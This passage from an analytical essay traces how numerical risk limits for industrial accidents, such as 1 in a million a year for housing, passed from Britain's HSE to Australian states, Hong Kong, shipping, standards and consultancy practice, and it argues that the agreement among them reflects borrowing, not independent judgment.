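Western Australia adopted its number first. After a public consultation, its Environmental Protection Authority announced in 1987 that it would accept a risk of 1 in a million for housing, reject a risk above 10 in a million, and examine anything in between more closely. In practice the authority required 1 in a million from the start, and in 1992 it dropped the higher figure for housing. It did not say then where either number had come from, but wrote that more than four years of use had shown 1 in a million to be practical and workable.

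The authority had consulted before it confirmed the limit, and it listed 40 submissions. They came from local councils, mining and chemical companies, conservation groups and two private individuals, among others. The respondents included HSE, the Dutch environment ministry, Singapore's pollution control department, Technica and the Australian branch of ICI. Several of these organisations had produced or spread the numbers, so their approval would have been weak evidence that the limit suited Western Australia, though the local councils and conservation groups were better placed to judge that.

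In the authority's summary of the comments, some people wanted a single value, and others wanted a band because risk estimates are so uncertain. Some thought existing plants should have a limit ten times more lenient, while others wanted the same limit for old and new. Many asked for separate criteria for different land uses. The summary does not mention anybody who disputed 1 in a million for housing. The authority decided that it did not know enough to set a number for accidents with many deaths and would consider each proposal on its merits, so it was willing to refuse a number that other governments had adopted.

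New South Wales published its criteria in 1990. The current edition is the New South Wales Department of Planning's *Risk Criteria for Land Use Safety Planning* (2011). The two states' limits for different land uses are very similar.

| Land use | New South Wales, 1990 (risk in a million per year) | Western Australia, 1992 (risk in a million per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, schools, old people's housing | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
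| Housing | 1 | 1 |
| Offices and shops | 5 | 10, in a buffer zone |
| Sports grounds and open space | 10 | 10, in a buffer zone |
| Industry | 50 at the site boundary | 50 at the site boundary, 100 from all plants together |

Matching limits are weak evidence of copying when they are powers of ten, but both states chose the unusual values of 0.5 for schools and 50 at the site boundary. Both also use the phrase "avoid avoidable risks" for the duty to look for safer sites and technologies. One of them almost certainly learned from the other, or both used the same draft. A national task force on hazardous industry and land use was among those who wrote to Western Australia, and it may have been the link. The two states' limits for schools and factories therefore count as one judgment.

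The department in New South Wales did reason about these figures. It based the limit for housing on somebody being at home all day and all year, so a place where people spend less time can have a higher limit. Somebody who works 40 hours a week in a shop is there for about a quarter of the week, so a limit of 5 in a million gives her an individual risk of about 1.2 in a million, close to the figure for housing. Schools have a lower limit because children are more vulnerable and less able to escape. But the same reasoning does not produce the figure for industry. Somebody working the same hours in a neighbouring factory would face a risk of about 12 in a million, and the department wrote only that people generally accept a higher risk in industrial areas.

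The New South Wales Department of Planning gave less support for the limit on which the others depend. It argued that a risk imposed on people should be low compared with the risks they already tolerate, and that 1 in a million a year is "demonstrably very low" beside the ordinary risk of death. It illustrated this with British death rates, not Australian ones. The lowest was for girls aged 5 to 14, at 1 in 8,696 a year. The Dutch argument was to take 1% of the lowest death rate, which here gives a little over 1 in a million, but the department did not make that calculation. Its comparison would equally support a limit of 1 in 100,000, which is about a thousandth of the average person's yearly risk of death.

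The British figures, which HSE also printed in 2001, are for deaths in 1999, so they cannot explain a number from 1990. The department's passage on how people see risks also repeats HSE's 2001 document almost word for word, including the examples of nuclear power, rail travel and genetic modification. The department had already been using the number for more than a decade when it borrowed that argument.

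New South Wales knew about the more lenient British limit but kept its own. The department described HSE's limits and supported the ALARP principle "without necessarily endorsing" the HSE criteria. It may have kept its stricter limit partly because it was planning new development, for which HSE's own advice is also stricter.

### Canada's three zones

The Major Industrial Accidents Council of Canada divided the land around a plant into three zones by location-specific risk and recommended different building restrictions in each. According to Lewis, the inner zone covers risks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year, the middle zone continues down to 1 in a million, and the outer zone lies beyond that. The house beside the invented plant would be in the inner zone.

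Two of the three boundaries are the same as HSE's upper and lower limits for the public, and the outer one is also the Dutch maximum. The council may have borrowed these numbers, but anyone drawing three lines a factor of ten apart in this range would have picked the same ones. Lewis reports that people thought the guidelines realistic for existing practice and compatible with criteria in other industries and countries. Neither point shows where the numbers came from. If the council chose them to match other countries' criteria, their compatibility is no evidence in their favour.

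The Canadian case also shows that a number can change meaning when it is used for zoning. HSE's two limits apply to the operator of a plant, whereas the Canadian scheme uses the same numbers to set boundaries between areas for different kinds of building. A reader who saw only the three numbers might count Canada as supporting the British scheme, the Dutch limit, or both.

### From chemical plants to hillsides

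Hong Kong has many steep slopes, and landslides and falling boulders can kill people in the buildings below. In 1997 its Geotechnical Engineering Office hired a consultancy, ERM-Hong Kong, to advise on how much risk from natural hillsides it should tolerate. *Landslides and Boulder Falls from Natural Terrain* (1998) recommended two options for interim guidelines. The consultants arrived at them by reviewing international practice and comparing the results with Hong Kong's 1993 guidelines for hazardous plants.

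The landslide guidelines explicitly used the plant guidelines as their benchmark, and those had in turn drawn on British, Dutch or Australian examples. The choice of benchmark needed a defence because the two risks differ. The owner of a chlorine store profits from it and can move it, whereas nobody profits from an unstable hillside, and the government may have to pay for all the work to make it safe. These differences could justify a more lenient limit for landslides. On the other hand, both hazards can kill people in their homes, and the government might reasonably give both groups equal protection.

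The consultants presented their first findings to government engineers and geotechnical firms in October 1997, and to a board that reviewed slope safety in November. An official from the Environmental Protection Department, which had issued the plant guidelines, read the draft. These reviewers could catch technical mistakes, but the department was unlikely to object to the use of its own guidelines as a benchmark. The government engineers planned to test the new slope guidelines at real sites and consult the wider profession before making them final.

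*Landslide Risk Management and the Role of Quantitative Risk Assessment Techniques* (2025), from Hong Kong's Geotechnical Engineering Office, still calls the guidelines interim, 27 years after their publication. It credits the division of risks into unacceptable, ALARP and broadly acceptable to overseas countries and gives Britain's HSE as its example. But only one of the guidelines' two options has a broadly acceptable region, and the office prefers the other, under which engineers must look for reasonable precautions however low the risk. So the office knew the British scheme, considered a version with all three regions, and chose to leave out the lowest. This is the clearest case among these governments of officials comparing two designs and choosing the less British one.

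The office also wrote that no national or international standard existed for landslide risk, and that setting criteria is partly a social and political matter. Specialists elsewhere therefore have few sources for such criteria. A Canadian government compilation of landslide guidance lists the ERM report among its sources, so Canadian specialists knew of it, but that doesn't mean anybody adopted its limits. If a Canadian town adopted them, its number would have passed through at least two Hong Kong documents, and the town might describe it as international practice.

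### What local review added

Most of these governments did some work of their own, but seldom on the number itself. They mostly decided who had to meet a limit, where it applied and how to calculate the risk. Hong Kong extended its guidelines to existing plants and kept 1 in 100,000. Western Australia held two public consultations and kept 1 in a million. The Danish study added barrier rules, and New South Wales worked out how to adjust the limit for shops and schools.

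Reviews did test whether industry could comply. Hong Kong took 13 years to bring everyone within its limit, and officials in Denmark and Western Australia judged that good plants could meet a limit of 1 in a million. These findings help another government with similar plants estimate what safety costs. They are less useful for deciding how much risk people should have to bear, since a limit can be affordable and still allow too much risk.

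The governments exercised more judgment in choosing between the foreign models. All four that set a single limit for housing chose one 10 or 100 times stricter than HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public, although New South Wales certainly knew of HSE's limit. Their choices therefore give some support to a strict limit for new development near plants, but none to 1 in 10,000 as a general maximum for the public.

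No government in the table is known to have derived its number independently. Every government that credited foreign practice also changed something. In the two cases where the source is unknown, the government may have reasoned carefully or simply copied.

| Case | Limit for people nearby, per year | First used or published | What the body added | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia | 1 in a million | 1987 | Public consultation, four years of trial, limits for other land uses | Adoption after local review or change (original source not named) |
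| Hong Kong, hazardous plants | 1 in 100,000 | 1988 | Review after four years, extension to existing plants | Adoption after local review or change (original source not named) |
| Denmark | 1 in a million | 1989 | Check that good plants could comply, rules for safety barriers | Adoption after local review or change (probably from the Netherlands) |
| New South Wales | 1 in a million | 1990 | Limits for other land uses | Source unknown for housing |
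| Canada, Major Industrial Accidents Council | Zone boundaries at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million | By 2007 | Building restrictions for each zone | Source unknown |
| Hong Kong, landslides | Two optional FN lines, still interim | 1998 | Comparison with the plant guidelines, preference for a version with no lower limit | Adoption after local review or change |

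## How professional bodies, standards and consultancies spread the numbers

Hong Kong, Denmark, Western Australia and New South Wales all chose limits for housing stricter than HSE's limit for the public. Shipping took HSE's three numbers unchanged, applying the workers' limit to crew and the public's limit to passengers and people ashore. The organisations that passed these numbers on usually mentioned how many others used them. Most of these remarks were fair, but together they made one regulator's scheme look like general practice.

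### How the limits reached shipping

As in Hong Kong, the method arrived before the limits, and it came from Britain. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea and killed 167 people. The disaster was part of the reason for the IMO's Formal Safety Assessment procedure, according to the IMO web page *Formal Safety Assessment*. The British government proposed the procedure to the IMO in 1993, according to IACS, a year after HSE published its revised scheme. Analysts list the hazards, estimate the risk, look for ways to reduce it, compare the costs with the benefits and recommend a rule. Once they have estimated the risk, somebody has to decide whether it is low enough.

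The IMO's early guidance had little about that decision. Around 2000 Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian ship certifier and consultancy, was drafting limits for its own ship rules and proposed the numbers that shipping uses now. It based them on limits "widely used in several industries". Most of those industries were probably British. When DNV specialists tabulated the limits of other industries 15 years later, only British chemical plants, the British transport of dangerous goods and London Underground had all three numbers.

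DNV had to make one judgment of its own, because HSE's scheme had no category for passengers. Passengers choose the voyage and benefit from it, unlike neighbours of a chemical plant, but they do not earn a living from the ship. DNV could have picked a number between the limits for workers and the public, such as 1 in 3,000, but it gave passengers the public limit already in the scheme.

DNV presented its limits as proposals for the industry to discuss, and hoped regulators would eventually accept a common set. It also calculated the risk to the average crew member on several types of ship, and all were within the tolerability band. HSE had refused to use averages as a standard because they can hide the risk to the people in most danger. DNV's result therefore showed that shipowners could meet the 1 in 1,000 limit with little trouble, but it didn't establish that the limit was strict enough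 for a deckhand.

The IMO's committees approved the *Guidelines for Formal Safety Assessment* (2002) and have revised them several times. In the second revision, the IMO calls the limits on individual risk illustrative, says that other industries use them widely, and cites HSE's 2001 document. This counts as a stated adoption on the grades used for governments. However, the numbers more likely came from HSE's earlier publications, or from consultants who had read them, because DNV had proposed the same numbers by about the time the 2001 document appeared.

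IMO member governments could have objected when the committees approved the guidelines. Trade unions had some access too, since their international confederation joined Norway in submitting a study of lifesaving equipment on bulk carriers. But governments had little reason to fight over limits that most ships already met and that the IMO called illustrative. Their approval, like the favourable response to HSE's consultation, shows little more than that the numbers were workable.

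The guidelines have also introduced many more analysts to the numbers. IACS counts more than 15 safety assessments submitted to the IMO, from countries including Denmark, Germany, Greece, Japan and South Korea. If each assessment used the guidelines' limits, these five countries could be added to a list of those that apply 1 in 1,000, even though none of them had to consider whether the number was right. IACS also cites later studies that found that measures recommended for bulk carriers had reduced the risk as predicted. This is a good reason to trust the procedure, but it gives little support for the limit of 1 in 1,000. Analysts mostly choose such measures by comparing costs with benefits, so the result would have been much the same with an upper limit of 1 in 500.

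The IMO can recalculate the sum worth spending to avert a death, but not its limits on individual risk. It derived the original $3 million from 1998 data, using a formula based on national income, life expectancy and the share of life spent working. Spouge and Skjong got about $7 million with data for 2012, and Germany and IACS proposed $8.7 million using data for 2019. The upper limit on individual risk, 1 in 1,000, can't be updated this way because the IMO has no calculation behind it. If seafaring became ten times safer, the limit would stay the same unless somebody reopened the question.

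### Comparing a number with its source

In 2013 DNV merged with a German competitor to form DNV GL. The European Maritime Safety Agency then hired the company to study how well passenger ships survive damage to the hull, including a review of the IMO's risk criteria. Spouge and Skjong compared these criteria with practice in aviation, road and rail transport, nuclear power, chemical plants, offshore oil and gas, and healthcare. They saw no reason to change the limits on individual risk, because the IMO already used HSE's limits.

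This comparison could not test the number, because the IMO took it from HSE. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that 1 in 1,000 is a sensible limit for seafarers. Suppose also that if the IMO had worked out its own limit from the dangers and rewards of life at sea, it would have had a 60% chance of arriving at 1 in 1,000 if that number was sensible and a 20% chance if it was not. A match with HSE would then raise the analyst's confidence from 50% to 75%. But because the IMO copied the number, the two were certain to match whether or not it was sensible, so her confidence should stay at 50%.

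A comparison of this kind can still catch some errors. It would have shown if the IMO had miscopied a limit, or if HSE had since changed its own. It could also have shown that industries that made their own judgments had chosen different limits, and to some extent it did, since three governments had stricter limits for people near chemical plants. But Spouge and Skjong attributed such differences partly to national laws, so these hardly counted against the IMO's limits, even though agreement with HSE counted in their favour.

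The same review did test the cost figure. The IMO's $3 million was based on a formula and data, and when Spouge and Skjong put newer data into the formula, they found that the figure should be more than twice as high. They could have tested the limits on individual risk in a similar way, for example by starting from death rates among seafarers, or by asking seafarers' unions and passengers how much risk a ship should be allowed to impose. That would have been a much larger job than the agency had ordered, and it might still have produced the same limit of 1 in 1,000.

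The reviewers' company had itself proposed the same limits around 2000, and Germany and IACS list work by Skjong among the sources of the formula for the cost figure. Few people know both ships and risk limits well enough for such a review, so some overlap was hard to avoid, and the two reviewers still recommended a much higher cost figure. But an agency that wanted a second opinion on the limits got it from the company that had recommended them.

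Four months after the report, Spouge, Skjong and Olufsen (2015) presented the results in shorter form to a conference on ship stability, in *Risk Acceptance and Cost Benefit Criteria Applied in the Maritime Industry*. They revised the table of individual risk limits, leaving out the industries that had no such limit and adding a row for shipping.

| | Report to the agency, February 2015 | Conference paper, June 2015 |
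|---|---|---|
| Entries in the table | 18 | 12 |
| Entries with no limit on individual risk | 7 | 0 |
| Entries with 1 in 10,000 for the public or passengers | 5 | 6 |
| Share with 1 in 10,000 | 28% | 50% |

No regulator had changed its position between February and June. The rows without limits were probably cut to save space, and the shipping row is useful for comparing ships with trains. Spouge and colleagues also explained beside the table that shipping uses HSE's limits. But people are more likely to copy a table than the text beside it. Someone who copied only the table would have six entries that seem to support 1 in 10,000. Four are British, one took its number from Britain, and the other is the International Commission on Radiological Protection.

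### The claim of international acceptance

In oil, gas and petrochemicals, Lewis made the broadest claim for the limits. He described them in 2007 as internationally accepted but did not list the countries that had accepted them. He credited only one regulator, HSE, with a number, and called it the first to use 1 in 1,000 as an upper limit. His scheme of three regions, with an ALARP band in the middle, also came from HSE's 2001 document.

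Lewis may have been right about the oil industry. Large oil companies work in many countries, some of which set no limits, and a company that applies one standard to all its sites would spread that standard around the world. But his claim was wrong about governments even then. The Netherlands had an upper limit on individual risk to the public 100 times stricter than the one Lewis gave. He discussed Dutch practice on societal risk, and questioned the merits of the Dutch FN line because it was so restrictive, but he did not mention the Dutch limit on individual risk beside his own table.

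He was also one of the limits' critics. He argued that the workers' limit was lenient, calculating from HSE's data that somebody would have to make 116 hang-gliding flights or 320 rock climbs in a year to run a risk of 1 in 1,000. Data on six kinds of British offshore installation also suggested that the limit was lenient. The stricter targets that companies set for new plants, often between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 3,300, are better evidence of what they thought reasonable, although they probably also reflect what a new plant can achieve at moderate cost.

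Two years later the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, published guidelines on how companies should develop their own risk criteria. According to Spouge and Skjong, the book reviews the countries that use limits on individual risk. This is useful to a company without limits of its own, which can look up what others do. But a review of practice adds no new judgment to those it describes. An engineer who finds the British limits in the American guidelines, Lewis's paper and DNV GL's tables may think that three sources have confirmed them, but all three are describing HSE's limits.

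The American guidelines also show how a term can spread without the reasoning behind it. HSE had separated "tolerable" from "acceptable" to describe what people consent to. The CCPS recorded that companies increasingly preferred "tolerable" too, but at least partly because they did not want the public to think they regarded the risks as acceptable. Spouge and Skjong report that American regulators avoid both words for legal reasons and instead use Latin terms for risks that are obviously significant and risks small enough to ignore.

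HSE's reasons have also changed in retelling. Lewis wrote that HSE chose a limit of 1 in 1,000 because that was about the risk in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing, but HSE had placed fishermen and demolition workers above that level. Lewis's readers would think that the most dangerous trades in Britain fall within the limit.

### From a standard to company targets

Standards can spread a scheme without spreading its numbers. The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as the automatic shutdown of a chemical reactor. Its annex on ALARP and tolerable risk presents the same three regions as HSE's scheme. The annex is for information only, so a company can meet the standard without using it. The annex's table of risk classes is an example that each industry would have to adapt.

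Engineers still need a number to apply the standard. The standard grades safety systems by how seldom they fail when needed, with each grade ten times more reliable than the one below, and engineers can't choose a grade without knowing how rare the accident has to be. In the process industries, the related standard IEC 61511 makes each company responsible for setting its own criteria to suit the site and the hazard. A company short of time can use HSE's criteria instead.

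Many companies then use the number in a layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA), a simplified risk assessment of one accident at a time. Suppose the invented gas plant could overfill its storage tank. The level gauge sticks once in 10 years, the operator misses the alarm one time in 10, and the relief system fails one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the gas escapes with a frequency of

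1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000 a year.

If the company's target for this accident is 1 in 100,000, the plant needs another layer of protection that cuts the frequency by a factor of 10, such as an automatic shutdown system that fails no more than one time in 10. If the target is 1 in a million, the plant needs a system that fails no more than one time in 100.

The target therefore determines how much safety equipment the plant gets, and companies often set it badly. In *Risk tolerability targets* (2018), Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues described the errors they had seen as consultants to British chemical companies. One was to assume that if the limit for one person is 1 in 100,000, the limit for ten people must be 1 in a million. But if ten people stand beside the tank, each of them still has a risk of 1 in 100,000. The limit on societal risk accounts for the larger number of victims,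 so dividing the individual limit by ten would produce a sensible shutdown system only by luck.

Another error, which the process-safety specialist Baybutt had also reported, is to compare the risk to a group with a limit for one person. Suppose an accident happens once in 20,000 years and kills one member of a shift of five, each equally likely to be the victim. Each member's risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, which exactly meets an individual limit of 1 in 100,000. If the engineer instead compares the accident's frequency of 1 in 20,000 with that limit, the plant seems to fail by a factor of five, and the company would pay for protection that its own rules do not require.

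Mistakes in the other direction are more dangerous. HSE's upper limit for workers covers all the dangers of a job, so the target for a single accident has to be a fraction of it. If a company used the full limit of 1 in 1,000 a year as the target for each of 20 possible accidents that would kill the same operator, it could expose him to a risk of about 1 in 50 a year and still pass every analysis. Stanley and colleagues explain that companies therefore have to adapt the limits. They suspect that some companies still use targets whose meaning their staff have forgotten.

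HSE and its laboratory had also noticed, in 2009, that companies using these analyses generally justified their targets poorly. A company that cannot explain its target is unlikely to have reached it through its own reasoning, which matters when counting companies as supporters of the limits. Stanley and colleagues add that major-hazard sites in Britain with their own criteria usually have to show that these are at least as strict as HSE's, so a British company's agreement with HSE is partly required. They conclude that HSE's limits are the most suitable for British sites because nobody has published any others since.

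Stanley and colleagues also changed HSE's reasoning slightly. They wrote that the limits rest on people's knowledge and acceptance of everyday risks such as car travel, but in 1992 HSE had used road deaths only to illustrate its limit for the public. A company that read their explanation would believe the number came from evidence about what the public accepts.

HSE's limits on societal risk show how a single published figure can be extended well beyond the case it was set for. In 2001 HSE said it would regard an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if its frequency exceeded once in 5,000 years. In 2012 its guidance for staff extended this point into a complete FN line, on which the permitted frequency falls tenfold for every tenfold rise in deaths. The guidance set a second line 100 times lower as the boundary of the broadly acceptable region. It drew on work by the researchers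 Ball and Floyd, so the slope had some analysis behind it. But an operator who checks an accident with five deaths, or 500, is using a limit that HSE worked out from a judgment about 50.

Stanley and colleagues proposed a method for deriving targets from HSE's limits and ready-made targets that companies could adapt. If many companies adopt the method, they will make fewer mistakes and their targets will look more alike. Someone comparing the targets in ten years may mistake the similarity for a shared judgment about risk.

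### What consultants tell their clients to do

Consultants have also done more than anyone else to document how much the limits differ. Spouge and Skjong tabulated the national limits and FN lines that disagree with HSE's. They also wrote that experts and political compromise had produced most risk criteria, and that some elements of them may seem arbitrary, which suggests that their consultancy was not only trying to sell a standard answer.

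They also warned against moving a limit on societal risk from one industry to another, but they thought limits on individual risk could "readily be applied to ships". They reasoned that people judge risks in much the same way wherever they have little control over their safety. This factual claim about people is in tension with their remark that there is no universal level of acceptable risk because people weigh risks against benefits. If the benefit matters when a whole society bears the risk, it presumably matters to a single passenger or neighbour too.

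A better argument for the transfer is that a limit on individual risk guarantees a minimum level of protection that everybody is entitled to, however useful the activity is. Spouge and Skjong describe this as the principle of equity. On that view, a more profitable industry should not get a more lenient limit, and it makes sense for ships and refineries to have the same one. However, the principle does not determine what the limit should be. A government that believed in equal protection could apply the Dutch limit to everything as consistently as the British one.

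Where Lewis had no accepted number to offer, he showed companies how to derive one. For accidents with many deaths, he imagined a company that believed it would not survive if it killed 10 or more people more often than once in 10 years, or 100 or more people more often than once in 300 years. These two points fix a line on the FN graph. If the company has 30 plants and shares the risk equally among them, each plant may have an accident with 100 or more deaths once in

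300 × 30 = 9,000 years.

This line is derived, since a different view of what the company could survive would change it. The numbers were only an illustration, but they give a line about 11 times more lenient than Hong Kong's at 100 deaths. What a company can survive depends on its shareholders, regulators and reputation, and may have little to do with the risk its neighbours should have to bear. So a client who follows the advice to judge for itself may arrive at a number that is independent of HSE but still a poor guide to acceptable risk.

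There are also good reasons to keep a common number that nobody has derived again. A ship registered in one country may sail between two others with a crew from a fourth, and the IMO's members would gain little from arguing over four different limits. Similarly, Spouge and Skjong wrote that the confusion caused by adopting their own suggested improvements to the IMO's criteria might outweigh the gain in clarity. These are sound reasons for shipping to keep 1 in 1,000, but they would be equally sound reasons to keep 1 in 2,000 if the IMO had started there.

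DNV gave its most direct advice on setting risk limits in a 2017 article on its website, *Risk criteria – how safe is safe enough?* It credited HSE with the influential division of risks into three regions. For anyone who needed limits, it called choosing from other organisations' criteria "a simple solution". The alternative was to develop them from first principles, as DNV had tried to do for the transport of dangerous goods in Europe. Either way, DNV wrote, the numbers represent the organisation's own judgment, which technical advice can guide but not determine.

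The article also has diagrams of example limits. DNV warned under the societal risk diagram that each application may need different values. It introduced the individual risk diagram simply as showing commonly used criteria.

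## Where the criteria differ and what that shows

When two regulators set different limits for the same danger, at least one of them made an independent choice. Agreement among the organisations that follow HSE isn't evidence of independent choice, because most of them took their numbers from the same place. Disagreements also help to show whether limits agree because regulators borrowed them or because they used similar accident statistics. Rich countries have similar death rates, so if those statistics determined the limits, the limits should be similar too.

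### Upper limits for the public

| Government | Upper limit per year | Who or what it covers | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1 in 10,000 | Anyone near a large industrial plant | A person |
| Hong Kong | 1 in 100,000 | Anyone outside a hazardous plant | Listed as a place, applied to a person |
| Flanders | 1 in 100,000 | Commercial land | A place |
| Flanders | 1 in a million | Housing areas | A place |
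| Wallonia | 1 in 100,000 | Houses | A place |
| Netherlands | 1 in a million | Homes, schools, hospitals | A place |

Hong Kong's limit is hard to place in either group. Spouge and Skjong list it as location-specific in their table, but their description of the guidelines refers to the risk to any individual, and Hong Kong's officials allow for the time people spend near a plant.

The British limit is numerically 100 times the Dutch one, and the gap widens when both are applied to the same person. For the woman living beside the hypothetical gas plant, individual risk is a quarter of the location-specific risk at her house. If the house were exactly at the Dutch limit, her individual risk would be 1 in 4 million a year, and HSE's upper limit is 400 times that.

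Flanders limits risk to 1 in 100,000 on commercial land, 1 in a million in housing areas, and 1 in 10 million at schools and hospitals, according to Duijm's review for the Danish Environmental Protection Agency. Spouge and Skjong give only the first figure, which makes Flanders look like Hong Kong, but its housing limit matches the Dutch one. Flanders and the Netherlands also both relax the limit for scattered houses and start their FN lines at ten deaths. These shared details suggest that Flanders borrowed much of the Dutch design, although it chose its own limit for schools.

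Wallonia, the other large region of Belgium, allows houses at ten times the risk that Flanders does, and does not consider societal risk. People in the two regions face much the same everyday dangers, so the difference is fairly strong evidence that officials decide how small a fraction of the ordinary risk a plant may add, and that accident statistics do not determine the limit for the public.

Britain and the Netherlands differ partly because HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 also has to cover old plants. For new housing, when Duijm wrote, HSE objected if a development would put more than 25 people above a risk of 1 in 100,000, or more than 75 above 1 in a million. This is much closer to the Dutch rule and fits Ale's finding that land use in the two countries came out much alike. But the two countries agree near the Dutch number, which leaves 1 in 10,000 without support from a foreign government.

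The best evidence of a separate judgment behind the 1 in 10,000 limit comes from British airports. In the 1990s researchers asked people who lived near airports how much they would want to be paid to accept a given risk from crashing aircraft, and treated the risk as intolerable if the sum was more than the cost of moving house. According to Spouge and Skjong, the government now regards 1 in 10,000 a year as the maximum and expects airport operators to offer to buy any home or workplace above it.

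This is a derivation, because the people who bore the risk supplied the answers, and different answers could have led to a different limit. But HSE had published the same number about nine years earlier, so the researchers would have known which result suited existing policy. Their choice of question probably mattered too, since a limit based on what residents would pay would probably have been much more lenient. A survey of what people would pay to reduce this kind of risk gave the same value as for road accidents, about £740,000 for each death averted. At that value, removing a risk of 1 in 10,000 is worth only £74 a year to each resident, so it would take decades to cover the cost of moving.

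### Countries that set no such number

Duijm reviewed seven countries, and only Britain, the Netherlands and Flanders set numerical limits on the risk to a person or a place. His finding that the countries agree on 1 in a million for the general population therefore rests on three governments, one of which had probably borrowed from another.

German planners assume that a pipe about 25 millimetres wide breaks, without estimating how often an accident will happen. They calculate how far the fire, blast or poisonous gas would reach in average weather and keep housing outside that distance. If they know little about the plant, they use a standard distance of 200 metres for propane or 1,500 metres for chlorine. They leave out the collapse of a whole tank, so at the invented gas plant they would consider the pipe fire and ignore the tank burst.

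A German distance still implies a level of risk. Duijm notes that one accident usually affects only a tenth or a hundredth of the area it could reach, because the wind blows one way. If the pipe broke once in 10,000 years and the gas reached a tenth of the surroundings, a house at the edge would have a yearly risk of at most 1 in 100,000. This is within the range of the other countries' limits, but nobody in Germany had to decide that it was the right number.

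France sorts accidents into broad classes of frequency and severity, and Iceland mostly uses fixed distances taken from fire protection. Germany and France have much the same accident statistics as Britain, and until 2020 all three worked under the same European law on major hazards. If reflecting on those statistics naturally led regulators to a yearly limit, Germany and France should have one. Their lack of one is only moderate evidence against independent agreement, since a country can share a judgment and express it as a distance. But any table of national limits leaves out the governments that preferred another method. The countries in the table had mostly adopted the same way of calculating risk, and they tended to adopt the limits along with it.

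### FN lines and their slopes

Hong Kong's FN line for hazardous plants is 0.001/N, so the permitted yearly frequency is 1 in 1,000 divided by the number of deaths. The Netherlands uses 0.001/N², which divides by the square of the number of deaths. The table adds the Flemish line and the one in HSE's 2012 guidance to its staff.

| | Formula | 10 or more deaths | 100 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
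| Britain | 0.01/N | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Hong Kong | 0.001/N | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Flanders | 0.01/N² | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Netherlands | 0.001/N² | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The Hong Kong and Dutch lines would start from the same frequency if both began at one death, but they are a factor of 10 apart at 10 deaths and a factor of 100 apart at 100. Hong Kong and Flanders agree at 10 deaths and differ tenfold at 100, so whether they count as agreeing depends on the number of deaths at which they are compared. At 100 deaths, the British line is 1,000 times more lenient than the Dutch.

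Duijm gives two arguments for a steep line. A large accident can overwhelm the emergency services, so more of the injured die, and it can kill a large share of one small community. He found no specific argument for making the permitted frequency fall with the square of the deaths, and suggested that accidents with up to about five deaths needed no extra weight. Spouge and Skjong cite British rail research from 2006 that asked people directly. After the researchers removed other factors, such as blame and lack of control, the public did not want extra weight on accidents with many deaths. If regulators had based the slope on this kind of public opinion, they would all have used the gentler formula.

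The Dutch and Flemish criteria therefore share a slope that nobody has justified with a calculation. This is weak evidence that one copied the other, because engineers rarely consider anything except N and N².

Spouge and Skjong expected FN lines to differ because activities differ in their benefits to society. Road tunnels can test this explanation because they do much the same job in every country. The upper line is 0.4/N² for Danish tunnels and 0.1/N for Czech and Italian ones. The Danish line is more lenient for accidents with fewer than four deaths and stricter for larger ones, and at 100 deaths it is 25 times stricter. A difference in benefits could hardly explain why Denmark's limit is more lenient for small accidents but stricter for large ones.

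Most of the calculations left out the benefits anyway. Spouge and Skjong found only one line outside shipping that had a method for including them, the British scheme for ports that handle dangerous goods, which allowed more risk to ports with more trade. When the British committee applied it, every port fell below the level that would have prompted a closer look at whether the trade was worth the risk, so the benefits made no difference to the result.

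The Czech tunnel lines also match that British scheme exactly, with an upper line of 0.1/N and a lower line of 0.0001/N. The British upper line goes back to the Canvey Island study, so if the Czechs took the lines from Britain, a judgment about oil and gas sites in the Thames estuary now applies to motorists in Czech tunnels. Spouge and Skjong do not give the source of the Czech lines. Powers of ten can match by chance, but a match on both lines and the slope makes borrowing the more likely explanation.

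### The Dutch line at Schiphol

In 1992 a cargo plane lost two engines after taking off from Schiphol airport, near Amsterdam, and crashed into a block of flats, killing 39 people on the ground as well as the crew. The Dutch government then considered applying its limits for hazardous plants to the airport. Schiphol exceeded the FN line by more than a factor of ten, and compliance would have prevented an expansion that the government thought essential to the economy, so it made the criteria advisory.

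In 1995 the government instead promised that the risk would not rise above its 1990 level, but it set no limit on societal risk (Post, Kooi and Weijts 2005, *Ontwikkeling van het groepsrisico rond Schiphol, 1990-2010*). The number of flights doubled between 1990 and 2004. In November 2003 a junior environment minister told parliament that the promise was not realistic.

Post, Kooi and Weijts (2006), in *Societal Risk Around Amsterdam Airport Schiphol*, calculated the size of the problem. For accidents with more than 40 deaths on the ground, the Dutch line for chemical plants allows

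0.001 / 40² = 1 in 1.6 million a year.

Around Schiphol the chance was about 1 in 13,000, or 120 times higher. One reason is that the line covers the surroundings of a single plant, typically 1 to 5 square kilometres, whereas the airport spreads its risk over an area 56 kilometres across. Size does not explain all of the difference, because when Post and colleagues divided the area into one-hectare squares, 20 of them each exceeded the line meant for a whole plant, the worst by a factor of five.

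Whether Schiphol complies depends on which government's limit an analyst uses. At 40 deaths, the airport would be about 12 times over the Flemish limit and about three times over Hong Kong's. It would easily comply with the British limit.

Spouge and Skjong took the episode to show that an FN line cannot move from one industry to another, because the benefits differ. The government's weighing of the airport's economic value supports them, but it came only after the government saw that the line would stop the expansion. The facts are also consistent with a line that was too strict from the start, which officials could keep for chemical plants because few of those came near it. Even for plants, Dutch authorities may accept a risk above the FN line if they have weighed the interests involved, whereas the limit of 1 in a million for housing is legally binding.

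The limit on individual risk was easier to apply to the airport. A 2002 decree used risk contours of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million to control building near the runways. The government kept the familiar numbers but applied them less strictly, allowing existing houses to stay between the two contours and ruling out only new ones.

To control the airport as a whole, the government limited the expected weight of aircraft crashing each year to 9.724 tons, almost twice the 1990 figure of about 5 tons. This limit does not depend on how many people live or work under the flight paths. New business premises close to the runways accounted for much of the rise in societal risk, and the airport could meet the weight limit however many of them developers built.

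### Why limits on individual risk look more alike

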